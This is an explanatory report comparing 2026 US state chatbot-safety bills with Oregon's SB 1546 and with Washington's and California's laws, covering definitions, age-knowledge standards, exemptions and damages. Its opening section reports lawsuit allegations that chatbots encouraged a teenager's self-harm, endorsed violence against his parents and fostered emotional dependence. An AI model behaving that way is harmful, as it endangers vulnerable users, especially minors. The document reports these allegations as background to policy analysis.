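# The 2026 state chatbot bills likened to Oregon's law, and Google's part in them

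## Why states began to regulate chatbots, up to January 2026

In early 2026, legislators in six US states (Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska) took up very similar bills on AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. The bills set out what companies must do when a user talks about suicide, with extra rules when the user is a child. That March, the AI newsletter Transformer reported in *Six states, one playbook* that the bills resembled a new Oregon law but added clauses shielding AI companies from liability in some circumstances, and that Google had intervened on at least three of them. Child-safety advocates argued that the bills would entrench weak protections. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected instead that Hawaii's bill could push companies into verifying their users' ages. Five of the bills became law, and Arizona's governor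 vetoed the sixth.

### The lawsuits

Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths did much to make chatbots a subject for state legislatures in 2025. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, filed the best-known suit in October 2024 against Character.AI, a company whose users talk with AI personas based on real or fictional people. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide seven months earlier, aged 14, after forming a deep attachment to the company's chatbots. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Garcia alleged Character.AI had no proper safeguards against such an attachment and did not respond adequately when her son wrote of harming himself. Other families later sued too. One suit alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had presented violence against his parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen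 time.

Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Both men had worked on conversational AI at Google and left in 2021 after the company refused to release a chatbot they had developed. The families' lawyers argued that the founders had developed Character.AI's underlying technology while at Google (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). In August 2024 Google rehired the two and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. By the time a Google representative proposed changes to Hawaii's bill in March 2026, the company had been a defendant in one of the cases that moved legislators to act.

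By that time Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, according to a filing of January 7, 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filings gave no terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in them. Judges still had to approve the settlements, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause. No jury therefore decided whether a chatbot's maker, or a larger company tied to its technology, is liable for a death of this kind.

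Suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, continued, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him, and OpenAI denied that its product was responsible. The National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the states' chief lawyers, wrote to technology companies in the summer of 2025 about protecting children and again in December about chatbots that feed users' delusions. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, became the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026).

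Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that played a leading role in California's debate, found in July 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that more than half used them regularly. Some companies acted before any law required them to. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and OpenAI and Meta changed how their chatbots respond to teenagers in distress.

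Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found the same concerns in the court complaints and the bills: design features that foster emotional dependence, and safety features that are missing or fail. It also observed that most of the proposed remedies come late, since a duty to offer a crisis line begins only after a user expresses distress. Legislators themselves connected the complaints to the bills. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* quotes the state's House majority leader, Joe Fitzgibbon, on "really horrific stories" of chatbots talking to young people about suicide and drugs.

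### California signs one bill and vetoes another

Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's law, SB 243, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

The signed text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It leaves out bots used only for customer service or office productivity, video-game characters that keep to the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotions. The definition leaves some cases unclear. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* gives the example of a chatbot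 that serves the same customer repeatedly, which might or might not count as sustaining a relationship.

Several of the law's duties apply whatever the user's age. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the company must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial. The company must also keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish the details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A company without such a protocol may not let its chatbot engage with users. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made.

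The law adds three duties when the company knows a user is a minor. The company must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, even where nobody would be misled. It must remind the minor, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. And it must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation.

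An earlier draft of the bill would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis from mid-2025. The signed law does neither. Common Sense Media supported the bill at that earlier stage, but by October its chief executive, James Steyer, was calling the result "basically a Nothing Burger" and blaming industry pressure, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). OpenAI praised the signing. The advocacy group Tech Oversight California said the industry spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against the state's AI bills in the first six months of the session. Steyer's charge is plausible given that figure, but the spending covered many bills, and the figure isn't evidence of who asked for these cuts.

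Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter measure, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, or LEAD for Kids (AB 1064), by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an official analysis that reprints the veto message, lists six kinds:

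- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help
- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
- erotic or sexually explicit interaction
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
- maximising engagement in a way that overrides the other limits

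The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation. The bill had already been narrowed. Bauer-Kahan's original version, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*, would also have banned social scoring of children and some facial recognition, and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information.

Newsom wrote that he shared the bill's aim but that restrictions this broad might amount to a total ban on minors' use of conversational AI. He thought teenagers needed to learn to use such systems safely, which they could not do if the systems were kept from them. His objection closely resembled the case that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had made for a coalition of opponents. Their argument depended on the word "foreseeably". They argued that a general-purpose chatbot will sometimes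 give advice on healthy eating, which could encourage an eating disorder in a child who already has one. The company would be liable even though it cannot know about the disorder unless the child mentions it. The opponents concluded that the only sure way to comply would be to shut out everyone under 18.

Bauer-Kahan replied that educational tools would have remained available. The bill's definition partly supports her, because it covered only chatbots that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering personal details, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could have avoided the bill's restrictions by switching those features off for minors. But the California Legislature analysis confirms that the definition included general-purpose products that behaved this way, such as the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case. The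 bill also left courts to decide how remote a risk must be before it is no longer foreseeable. "Total ban" overstates the bill's likely effect, though a cautious company might well have barred minors from its chatbots.

Newsom promised to work with legislators in 2026 on a new bill that would build on SB 243. By early February, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, which had disagreed about that law, were working together on a California ballot initiative to set rules on chatbots and minors.

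### The parts of a chatbot law

Every chatbot law has to specify whom it covers, what it requires, when a user counts as a minor, and who can enforce it. The duties usually apply to the *operator*, the person or company that makes a chatbot available to the public. When a Californian talks to a persona on Character.AI, for example, Character.AI is the operator.

States define chatbots in different ways. California defines them by what they are capable of, while New York defines them by how they behave, such as whether they retain what a user has told them and raise emotional subjects unprompted. The GUARD Act, a federal proposal, defines them by the purpose for which a company designed or marketed them. These definitions determine which companies have to comply. A definition based on capability can cover a tutoring program that nobody sells as a companion. Legislators then exclude such programs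 through carve-outs, which are clauses that exempt a product, a company or a kind of claim from the law.

The bills agree more on what they require. Nearly every bill the Future of Privacy Forum examined in early 2026 requires a notice that the user is dealing with a machine, and almost every bill then advancing requires some response to signs of self-harm. The details differ. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of the state's law on AI companions, requires operators to give the notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours as it continues. New York's rule covers both adults and children, while California requires three-hour reminders only for known minors.

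Much of the dispute over children concerns the word "known". A 15-year-old who gives no age, or a false one, receives SB 243's extra protections only if the operator knows the user is a minor. Lawyers call the degree of certainty a law requires a knowledge standard. Advocates told Axios that an operator's knowledge is hard to establish and that companies can easily plead ignorance. From January 2027, LEAD for Kids would have required operators to treat a user as a child unless they had reasonably determined otherwise. Such a rule protects a 15-year-old who gives no age, but it also gives companies a reason to check the ages of adults.

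Depending on the law, injured people, the state, or both can enforce it. A *private right of action* lets an injured person sue without waiting for the state to act. Under SB 243, for example, a user injured because an operator had no self-harm protocol could sue the operator. *Statutory damages* are a fixed sum per violation that a claimant can recover without proving the amount of the loss. A claimant under SB 243 must still show a real injury, but someone who proved a $200 loss from a single violation would receive $1,000. Statutory damages make small claims worth bringing and can add up quickly for a company with many users.

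Under *attorney-general-only enforcement*, by contrast, only the state's attorney general may sue over a violation. As an example of the attorney general's powers, New York's law allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop a violation and to seek up to $15,000 for each day it continues (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*). This money is a penalty, and an injured family has no claim to it.

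A legislature can also declare that breaking a chatbot rule is an *unfair or deceptive act or practice*, the general offence in consumer-protection law, which makes existing remedies available. Maine did so for businesses that let customers mistake a chatbot for a person, as the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) sets out. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, and consumers can sue if they show financial harm, according to Verrill's *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

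Older law applies to chatbots even where no chatbot statute exists. Kentucky's suit is based on privacy and consumer-protection law, and the families' suits against Character.AI relied on claims such as negligence and product liability. SB 243 expressly preserves all such claims. Other states' new statutes can do the same, or they can limit people's existing rights to sue.

### The bills pending in early 2026

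Counts of the bills before state legislatures vary by source and date. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) put the number at 51 on February 1, but the law firm warned that this was low because it had filed some broader bills under other headings. On February 5 Bloomberg Government reported that the Future of Privacy Forum had counted about 70. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 78 bills in 27 states that month, a figure that Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) cites. The Forum's own count had risen to 98 bills in 34 states by March, which suggests that differing definitions explain only part of the variation. By June, eleven states had passed chatbot laws, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026).

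Both parties were filing chatbot bills. Democrats had introduced 53% of those on the Forum's March list and Republicans 46%. Legislators may also have thought these bills were less likely to meet federal opposition. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy exempted child-safety protections, as Baker Botts pointed out. Troutman Pepper Locke saw no sign that the order had slowed the filing of new bills.

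Legislators borrowed freely from one another. LEAD for Kids openly used New York's definition of a companion chatbot for the sake of uniformity, and many of the 2026 bills built on New York's or California's wording. Legislators also used text from outside groups. Lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions of the People-First Model Chatbot Bill, which three consumer and privacy organisations had written. Because such open copying was common, similarity between two states' bills is by itself weak evidence of who drafted them.

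## Oregon's law on AI companions, February to March 2026

Transformer compared the six states' bills to Oregon's Senate Bill 1546, which passed in just over a month with almost no opposition. The law covers fewer chatbots than California's SB 243 but gives minors more protection, and it lets injured users sue.

### Passage through the legislature

The bill came from the state Senate's committee on early childhood and behavioural health. The committee's chair, Lisa Reynolds, a paediatrician, led the effort to pass it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). At the hearings, supporters cited figures showing that 28% of American teenagers used chatbots daily and that 20% had seriously considered suicide. Neither figure measures how often chatbots contribute to teenagers' distress. Nieubuurt (2026) notes in *SB 1546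 B Staff Measure Summary* that the House committee also discussed examples of chatbots' exchanges with suicidal young people.

The bill had its first reading on February 2. The Senate committee approved an amended version on February 12 by 4 to 1, and the full Senate passed it a week later by 26 to 1. A House committee amended the bill again on February 26, and the House passed it on March 4 by 52 to 0. The Senate approved the House's changes on March 5 by 28 to 2, according to PolicyRisk's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026).

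Governor Tina Kotek signed the bill on March 31. Some accounts give April 1, but FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026) reproduces the legislature's action history, which lists March 31. Kotek also attended a ceremonial signing on May 7. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Troutman Pepper Locke found that nobody testified publicly against the bill. All the written testimony that FastDemocracy lists with a position is supportive or neutral, and the supporters include Lines for Life and the Oregon Unplugged coalition. No AI company appears on the list, but many entries have no affiliation, and the list would not include private conversations with legislators.

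The Senate committee rewrote most of the bill. As introduced, the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covered software that could do any one of four things, including generating output that can influence a person's behaviour, which almost any chatbot can do. On February 11, a draft amendment that Reynolds requested, the Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill 1546* (2026), replaced the four with three narrower behaviours typical of a companion. The draft joined these with "or", so any one would have been enough, but the final law joins them with "and", so all three are required. Since the House amendment changed only the self-harm protocol, the Senate committee must have made that change when it adopted a different amendment on February 12.

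Legislators also dropped several duties from the original bill. Operators would have had to put a notice before every response, interrupt any conversation about suicide, remind minors hourly to take a break, and report each year to the Oregon Health Authority. But the rewrite added protections, including limits on romantic and emotionally dependent statements to minors.

Lawyers' summaries of the law still list some of the dropped duties, none of which appear in the final text. Baker Botts (2026) described forced interruptions, hourly reminders and reports to the Health Authority as requirements of the bill that both chambers had passed. Miller Nash (2026), written after the bill became law, also lists a duty to interrupt conversations.

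### Which chatbots count as companions

The final text, also titled the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship with a user, whether platonic, intimate or romantic. The system must do so by all of the following means:

- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, in order to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged
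- asking emotional questions that the user has not prompted
- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user

An app would probably qualify if its chatbot remembers that a user was lonely last night, asks about it the next morning and keeps the conversation going. It would not qualify if the chatbot discusses the loneliness only when the user brings it up, even if it remembers the user and talks at length. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) points out that the definition closely follows the one in New York's earlier law.

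It is debatable how far the definition covers general-purpose chatbots. Baker Botts read it as excluding general-purpose assistants, while the Future of Privacy Forum warned that a personalised chatbot could meet the definition even if nobody designed or marketed it as a companion. The words "designed to simulate" weaken the Forum's reading, because they seem to exclude a chatbot that merely happens to behave like a friend. But a company that deliberately adds memory and unprompted check-ins to a general assistant may struggle to argue that it did not design the assistant to behave that way.

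Troutman Pepper Locke noted that the law also leaves "emotional topics" and "personal" undefined. A loan application is personal in an ordinary sense, and a shopper may feel strongly about clothes. The law firm conceded that such examples might seem exaggerated, but a claimant may need only a plausible argument to get past an early motion to dismiss and press for a settlement.

The law also exempts three kinds of product. The broadest exemption covers software that operates "solely" for one of several purposes, including customer service, education, financial services, productivity, business operations and support for patient care in a facility. Software can lose this exemption as it changes, and Baker Botts gives the example of a hospital's appointment chatbot that a vendor later updates to ask patients how they are feeling. The hospital could be responsible even though it only licensed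 the product, because an operator is anyone who "controls or makes" a companion available to users in Oregon.

Video-game characters are exempt if they limit their replies to the game and do not respond on subjects such as self-harm or sex. Stand-alone voice-activated speakers are exempt without any such condition. Oregon's original bill would have covered a speaker that behaved like a companion, as California's law still can, but Oregon's legislators deleted that limit on the exemption.

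### What operators must do

If a reasonable person would take the companion for a human, the operator must post a clear notice that its output is artificial. For adults, the law does not specify when the notice must appear or how often. If the user is a minor, the operator must give notice even when nobody would mistake the product for a person.

Every operator must also have a protocol for suicide and self-harm before letting anyone in Oregon use the companion. The protocol must use "evidence-based methods" to detect when a user expresses thoughts or intentions of suicide or self-harm, and it must prevent the chatbot from encouraging them. The chatbot must then refer the user to the national 988 crisis line, with contact details and a link. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer an accredited youth peer-support line instead.

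If a user kept expressing such thoughts after the referral, the February 11 draft would have had the chatbot repeat it until they stopped. The law instead requires operators to use clinical best practice to decide what "additional intervention" the chatbot provides. This allows a more useful response than repeating the referral, but the law does not specify how much an operator must do. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the provision with an unenacted Virginia bill that would have required reasonable efforts to alert emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases. Oregon's text mentions no such alert and has the companion itself provide the intervention, so a duty to call the police seems unlikely.

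An operator has further duties when it "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. This standard is broader than California's, which depends on what the operator knows. A 15-year-old who never gives an age but asks for help with ninth-grade homework might give an Oregon operator reason to believe that the user is a minor. The law does not require age checks or list the signs that operators must notice.

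For these users, the operator must have the companion disclose that its output is artificial and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from:

- producing sexually explicit images or suggesting that the minor engage in sexual conduct
- making statements that would lead a reasonable person to think it is human
- using rewards or affirmations to reinforce behaviour or prolong use
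- responding with simulated distress or guilt when the minor wants to leave or delete the account
- misrepresenting its identity, capabilities or training data

The law's ban on statements that make a chatbot seem human lists four kinds: claims to be sentient, simulated emotional dependence, romantic interest or sexual innuendo, and role-play of romance between adults and minors. If a chatbot expressed romantic interest in a 14-year-old while making clear that it is a machine, its operator might argue that the statement misleads nobody and so falls outside the ban. Legislators probably meant to ban all four kinds in every case, but the text does not settle the point. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, adds that limits on what a chatbot can express may raise First Amendment concerns.

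Finally, operators must post a public report by December 31 each year that describes their self-harm protocol and gives the number of crisis referrals in the preceding calendar year, without identifying anyone. Taken literally, this requirement means a report posted in 2027 would count referrals from 2026, before the law applied, so figures for the law's first year might not appear until 2028. The count is also a limited measure of safety because it leaves out users whose distress the chatbot failed to detect.

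### Who can sue, and for how much

Anyone who loses money or property, or suffers another actual injury, because an operator broke the law can sue in an Oregon court. A successful claimant receives the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 "for each violation". The court can also order the operator to stop the violation and pay the claimant's legal fees.

The law gives the attorney general no power to enforce it. Miller Nash contrasts this with Oregon's privacy and consumer-protection statutes, which the attorney general can enforce. Operators remain subject to those other laws, but some breaches of SB 1546 may have no practical consequence. For example, if an operator never posts its yearly report, it is hard to see which user could prove an injury.

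The size of a claim depends on what counts as a violation, which the law does not define. Troutman Pepper Locke noted that a violation might occur each time someone uses a deficient companion, or several times in one conversation.

Suppose an operator does nothing to stop its companion from claiming to be human, and 500 users it knows are minors each receive 40 messages making that claim. Suppose also that all 500 can prove they were injured as a result, but none has actual damages above $1,000. If a court counts one violation per user, each user receives $1,000 and the operator pays $500,000. If the court counts each message as a violation, each user receives $40,000 and the operator pays $20 million.

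The counting method matters even for a user with a larger loss. Someone who proved $5,000 in actual damages would receive that amount under the per-user count, because it exceeds the $1,000 minimum, but would receive $40,000 under the per-message count.

The law firm Baker Botts similarly estimated that counting violations per message could bring one user's claim to tens of thousands of dollars and a class action to tens of millions. It compared Oregon's law to Illinois's biometric privacy act, which has produced thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. These are warnings to business clients about the worst case. Every claimant in Oregon must show that the violation injured them, and many users of a noncompliant chatbot could not.

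Operators could also argue from the wording of the duties that violations should not be counted by message. In the example, the law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent claims of being human, but does not make each false claim unlawful by itself. An operator could say that it failed once, by not taking those measures, however many messages followed. Claimants could answer that the operator owed the duty to each minor and broke it again in each conversation. No court can settle the question under Oregon's law before it takes effect in 2027.

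### How Washington's law differs

Washington passed its own chatbot law, HB 2225, in the same month. Governor Bob Ferguson, who had requested the bill, signed it on March 24, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The law also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Systems designed to simulate a relationship through all three listed behaviours | Systems that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over several interactions |
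| Educational software | Exempt if it operates solely for education | Exempt only if it serves specific curriculum goals and offers no open-ended companionship |
| When duties toward minors apply | The operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor | The operator knows that the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Injured users and the attorney general, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
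| Fixed damages | $1,000 per violation, if greater than the actual loss | None |

Washington's definition, like California's, depends on what a chatbot can do, so it can cover a general assistant that never asks an unprompted emotional question. But Washington defines a user as someone who interacts with the chatbot for personal use, which Gluck thinks may exclude workplace tools.

Washington's law is also stricter about notices and manipulation. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours, even if nobody would be misled. For minors, the interval is one hour. The law lists eight manipulative techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, including encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship. Operators' self-harm protocols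 must cover eating disorders, which Oregon's text does not mention. Oregon has more detailed rules on what happens after a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and only Oregon requires reminders to take a break.

When Kotek held her signing ceremony, Reynolds said Oregon's law "is considered one of the strongest of its kind in the nation", according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Signs Bills to Strengthen Oregon's Behavioral Health Workforce*. That is a fair description of its crisis protocol and fixed damages, but Washington's law covers more chatbots and prohibits more kinds of manipulation.

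The Future of Privacy Forum's comparisons are inconsistent on damages. The summaries that open Gluck's chart and *The Rest of the West* attribute fixed damages to California and Washington, but the detailed enforcement sections name California and Oregon. Oregon's final text confirms the $1,000 figure. According to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, Washington claimants can recover their actual losses, which a court may increase up to threefold within a $25,000 cap. All three states let injured users sue, whereas the Forum observed that most chatbot bills proposed in 2026 relied mainly on state attorneys general for enforcement.

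## What the six bills said, January to March 2026

The six bills that Transformer likened to Oregon's law resemble one another much more closely than they resemble Oregon's. All six regulate a "conversational AI service" (some spell out "artificial intelligence"). This category includes general-purpose chatbots, but the bills exempt a long list of products. Oregon's law regulates only AI companions. The six bills rely on the attorney general for enforcement, while Oregon's relies on lawsuits by injured users.

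The table compares the bills as legislators introduced them, in order of date, with Oregon's final law in the last row.

| Bill | First reading or filing (2026) | Young users protected | What the operator must know about age | What a violator could owe | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2311 | January 15 | Account holders | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, with penalties capped at $500,000 | Barred |
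| Nebraska LB 1185 | January 21 | Account holders | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | Actual damages plus at least $1,000 per violation, with penalties capped at $500,000 | None created |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | January 23 | Account holders and guests | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, with penalties capped at $1 million | Barred |
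| Idaho S 1297 | February 13 | Account holders | Actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | Same as Arizona | Barred |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | February 19 | All users | Knowledge or reasonable certainty | $1,000 per violation, no cap | Not mentioned |
| Georgia SB 540 | February 19 | Account holders | No standard stated | Up to $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000 | Not mentioned |
| Oregon SB 1546 (final) | February 2 | All users | Knowledge or reason to believe | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, no cap | Allowed for injured users |

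### What counts as a conversational AI service

The earliest text, the Arizona Legislature's *artificial intelligence service; disclosures; requirements* (2026), defines the service as software that is "accessible to the general public" and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". The other five bills contain both phrases. ChatGPT clearly fits this definition, whereas its status under Oregon's law depends on whether OpenAI designed it to simulate a relationship. Eichen and Leong, who compared the chatbot laws that states had passed by June 2026, called this the broadest of three ways of defining which chatbots a law covers.

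Each bill then exempts the same six kinds of product, in the same order:

- products designed and marketed mainly for developers or researchers
- features within another application or website that is not itself a conversational AI service
- products designed for "a narrow and discrete topic"
- products designed and marketed mainly for commercial use by businesses
- voice-activated speakers and assistants for consumer devices
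- products that a business uses only internally

*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) puts the Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska bills in one category, named partly for its "extensive exclusions".

None of the bills defines a narrow topic, so the exemption for chatbots limited to one could be broad. A mathematics tutor would probably qualify, but so might a chatbot designed only to discuss anxiety, and its operator would then need no protocol for users who mention suicide. The exemption for voice assistants is wider than Oregon's, which covers only a "stand-alone" device such as a smart speaker. The six bills exempt a voice-activated assistant for any consumer electronic device, which could include the one on a phone.

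The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) adds a seventh exemption, for services open only to people who have a commercial agreement, an enterprise contract or a similar arrangement with the operator. The words "enterprise contract" suggest that the drafters had corporate customers in mind, though the seller of a subscription-only chatbot might argue that every subscriber has a qualifying agreement.

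The Arizona, Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska bills define an operator as someone who both develops a service and makes it available to the public. If a gaming forum licenses a finished chatbot from a software firm and puts it on the forum's website, it is unclear whether either company is an operator. Hawaii's bill avoids this problem by covering anyone who "develops or makes available" a service, and Georgia's also covers those who own or control one.

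None of the six bills treats an app store or search engine as an operator solely because it provides access to a chatbot. Google would therefore not be responsible for ChatGPT just because people can find it through Google Search. If Google built its own chatbot into the search page, it would have to rely on the exemption for features within other products.

### Chatbots inside other products

Transformer reported in March that Georgia's bill was the only one that didn't exempt embedded chatbots, meaning those offered as a feature inside another application or website. Georgia's bill did lack the exemption at the time, but all six bills contained it when legislators introduced them.

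The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) originally exempted any chatbot that "is a feature within another software application". A Senate committee kept that exemption in its replacement text, the *substitute to SB 540* (2026). The Senate then removed it on the floor by adopting *Floor Amend 2* (2026), which lead sponsor Senator Anavitarte wrote with two others. The Senate passed the bill on March 6, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540* (2026). The passed version, also titled *Senate Bill 540* (2026), has five exemptions instead of six.

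The Hawaii Legislature's original bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), contradicted itself. It expressly covered "any system that is integrated into" another social media platform, application or website, but exempted a feature within another application. A chatbot inside a social media app would have fallen under both clauses. A court might well have applied the exemption, because the bill listed it as something the definition "does not include". But that reading would have left the words about integrated systems with almost no effect.

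By March, Hawaii's senators had deleted those words and kept the exemption, so their second draft fits Transformer's description. It has the same title as the original, the Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026).

The Arizona House also kept the exemption when it passed its bill in February. Its version, again titled *artificial intelligence service; disclosures; requirements* (Arizona Legislature, 2026), added exemptions for customer service and shopping help. Colorado's and Nebraska's bills, still in committee, included the exemption. Idaho's bill had it from the start, though senators amended the bill on March 17, just before Transformer's report.

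Oregon's law has no equivalent. It exempts software according to its purpose, such as education or productivity, wherever the software appears.

### Which minors the bills protect

In Arizona, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska, the extra protections apply only to minors who have an account or profile. Hawaii's original bill also covered anyone who used a chatbot "as a guest or through a temporary account", but the Senate had removed guests from the bill by March. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) protects any "user" the operator knows is a minor, with or without an account.

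Transformer contrasted Hawaii's rule, which depends on what the company knows, with Arizona's, which it described as limited to account holders. Arizona's bill has both limits, because it defines a minor as someone the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, is under 18. The Idaho and Nebraska bills also have both limits.

"Reasonable certainty" is a stricter standard than Oregon's "reason to believe". A request for help with ninth-grade homework might meet Oregon's standard, but an operator in Idaho could argue that a parent or teacher might ask for the same help. The case for certainty is much stronger if the user writes "I turned 15 last week".

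Georgia's bill has no knowledge standard. Taken literally, its protections apply to every account holder who is a minor, even one who gave a false age. Operators would probably ask a court to read some knowledge requirement into the text. If the court refused, operators could be sure of complying only by checking every account holder's age or giving all of them the protections for minors.

Three cases show how these clauses work together. The first is a general-purpose chatbot that a company offers as a stand-alone app, which all six bills cover. If a 15-year-old opens an account and gives her real age, the company owes her the extra protections in all six states. Oregon's law would protect her only if the chatbot met its definition of a companion.

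If the same company put an assistant inside a document editor, five of the original bills would clearly exempt it as a feature of another product, and Hawaii's probably would too. After its floor amendment, Georgia's bill could cover the assistant unless the company designed and marketed it mainly for businesses. Oregon's law would not normally cover it, because helping someone edit a document doesn't make software a companion. The exemption for embedded features matters more for an AI friend inside a social media app, which the six bills would generally exempt but Oregon's law would cover if it showed all three companion behaviours.

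The last case is a 15-year-old who uses the stand-alone chatbot without an account and mentions her age. Arizona's, Georgia's, Idaho's and Nebraska's bills give her none of the extra protections, even if the operator is certain she is a minor. Colorado's bill protects her, as did Hawaii's before the Senate removed guests from its coverage. All six bills require the operator to follow its crisis protocol if she mentions suicide, because that duty covers every user.

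### Sexual content and simulated attachment

Most of the six bills require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent three kinds of sexual output to minors: images of sexually explicit conduct, "direct statements" that the minor should engage in such conduct, and statements that "sexually objectify" the minor. A chatbot could write an explicit story about two fictional adults without clearly producing any of the three. Colorado's bill closes this gap by covering text and audio as well as images, and by barring "erotic or sexually explicit interactions" with the minor. Georgia's bill replaces "direct statements" with statements that "suggest" sexual conduct, which is closer to Oregon's wording.

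Most of the bills also require reasonable measures to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to think the chatbot is human. Arizona, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska list four examples: claims to be sentient or human, simulated emotional dependence, romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-play of romance between an adult and a minor. Hawaii's original bill omits the role-play example.

This wording has the same weakness as Oregon's, because it may not cover a chatbot that admits to being a machine. Colorado's bill instead bars statements that simulate emotional dependence, and lists claims to be human, innuendo and role-play as examples. A chatbot that admits to being a machine could still break that rule.

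All six bills prohibit giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" to increase their use of the chatbot. A badge for every seventh consecutive day of chatting would be allowed, because the child can predict it. Oregon's law covers rewards and affirmations on any schedule. It also bars a companion from simulating distress when a minor wants to leave, which none of the six bills mentions specifically.

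Unlike Oregon's law, the six bills require operators to offer minors tools to manage their privacy and account settings. Most of the bills give the same tools to parents of children under 13, and to parents of teenagers "as appropriate based on relevant risks". Hawaii's original bill sets the age at 16, and Georgia's gives the tools to parents of any minor. Colorado's requires controls over whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations and whether the company trains its AI on the child's data.

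The bills also require operators to tell minors that they are talking to an AI. Operators can usually do this with either a permanent on-screen label or a notice at the start of each session and every three hours. Hawaii's bill originally set the interval at one hour and required each notice to include a reminder to take a break. An operator that chose the permanent label would not have to give break reminders.

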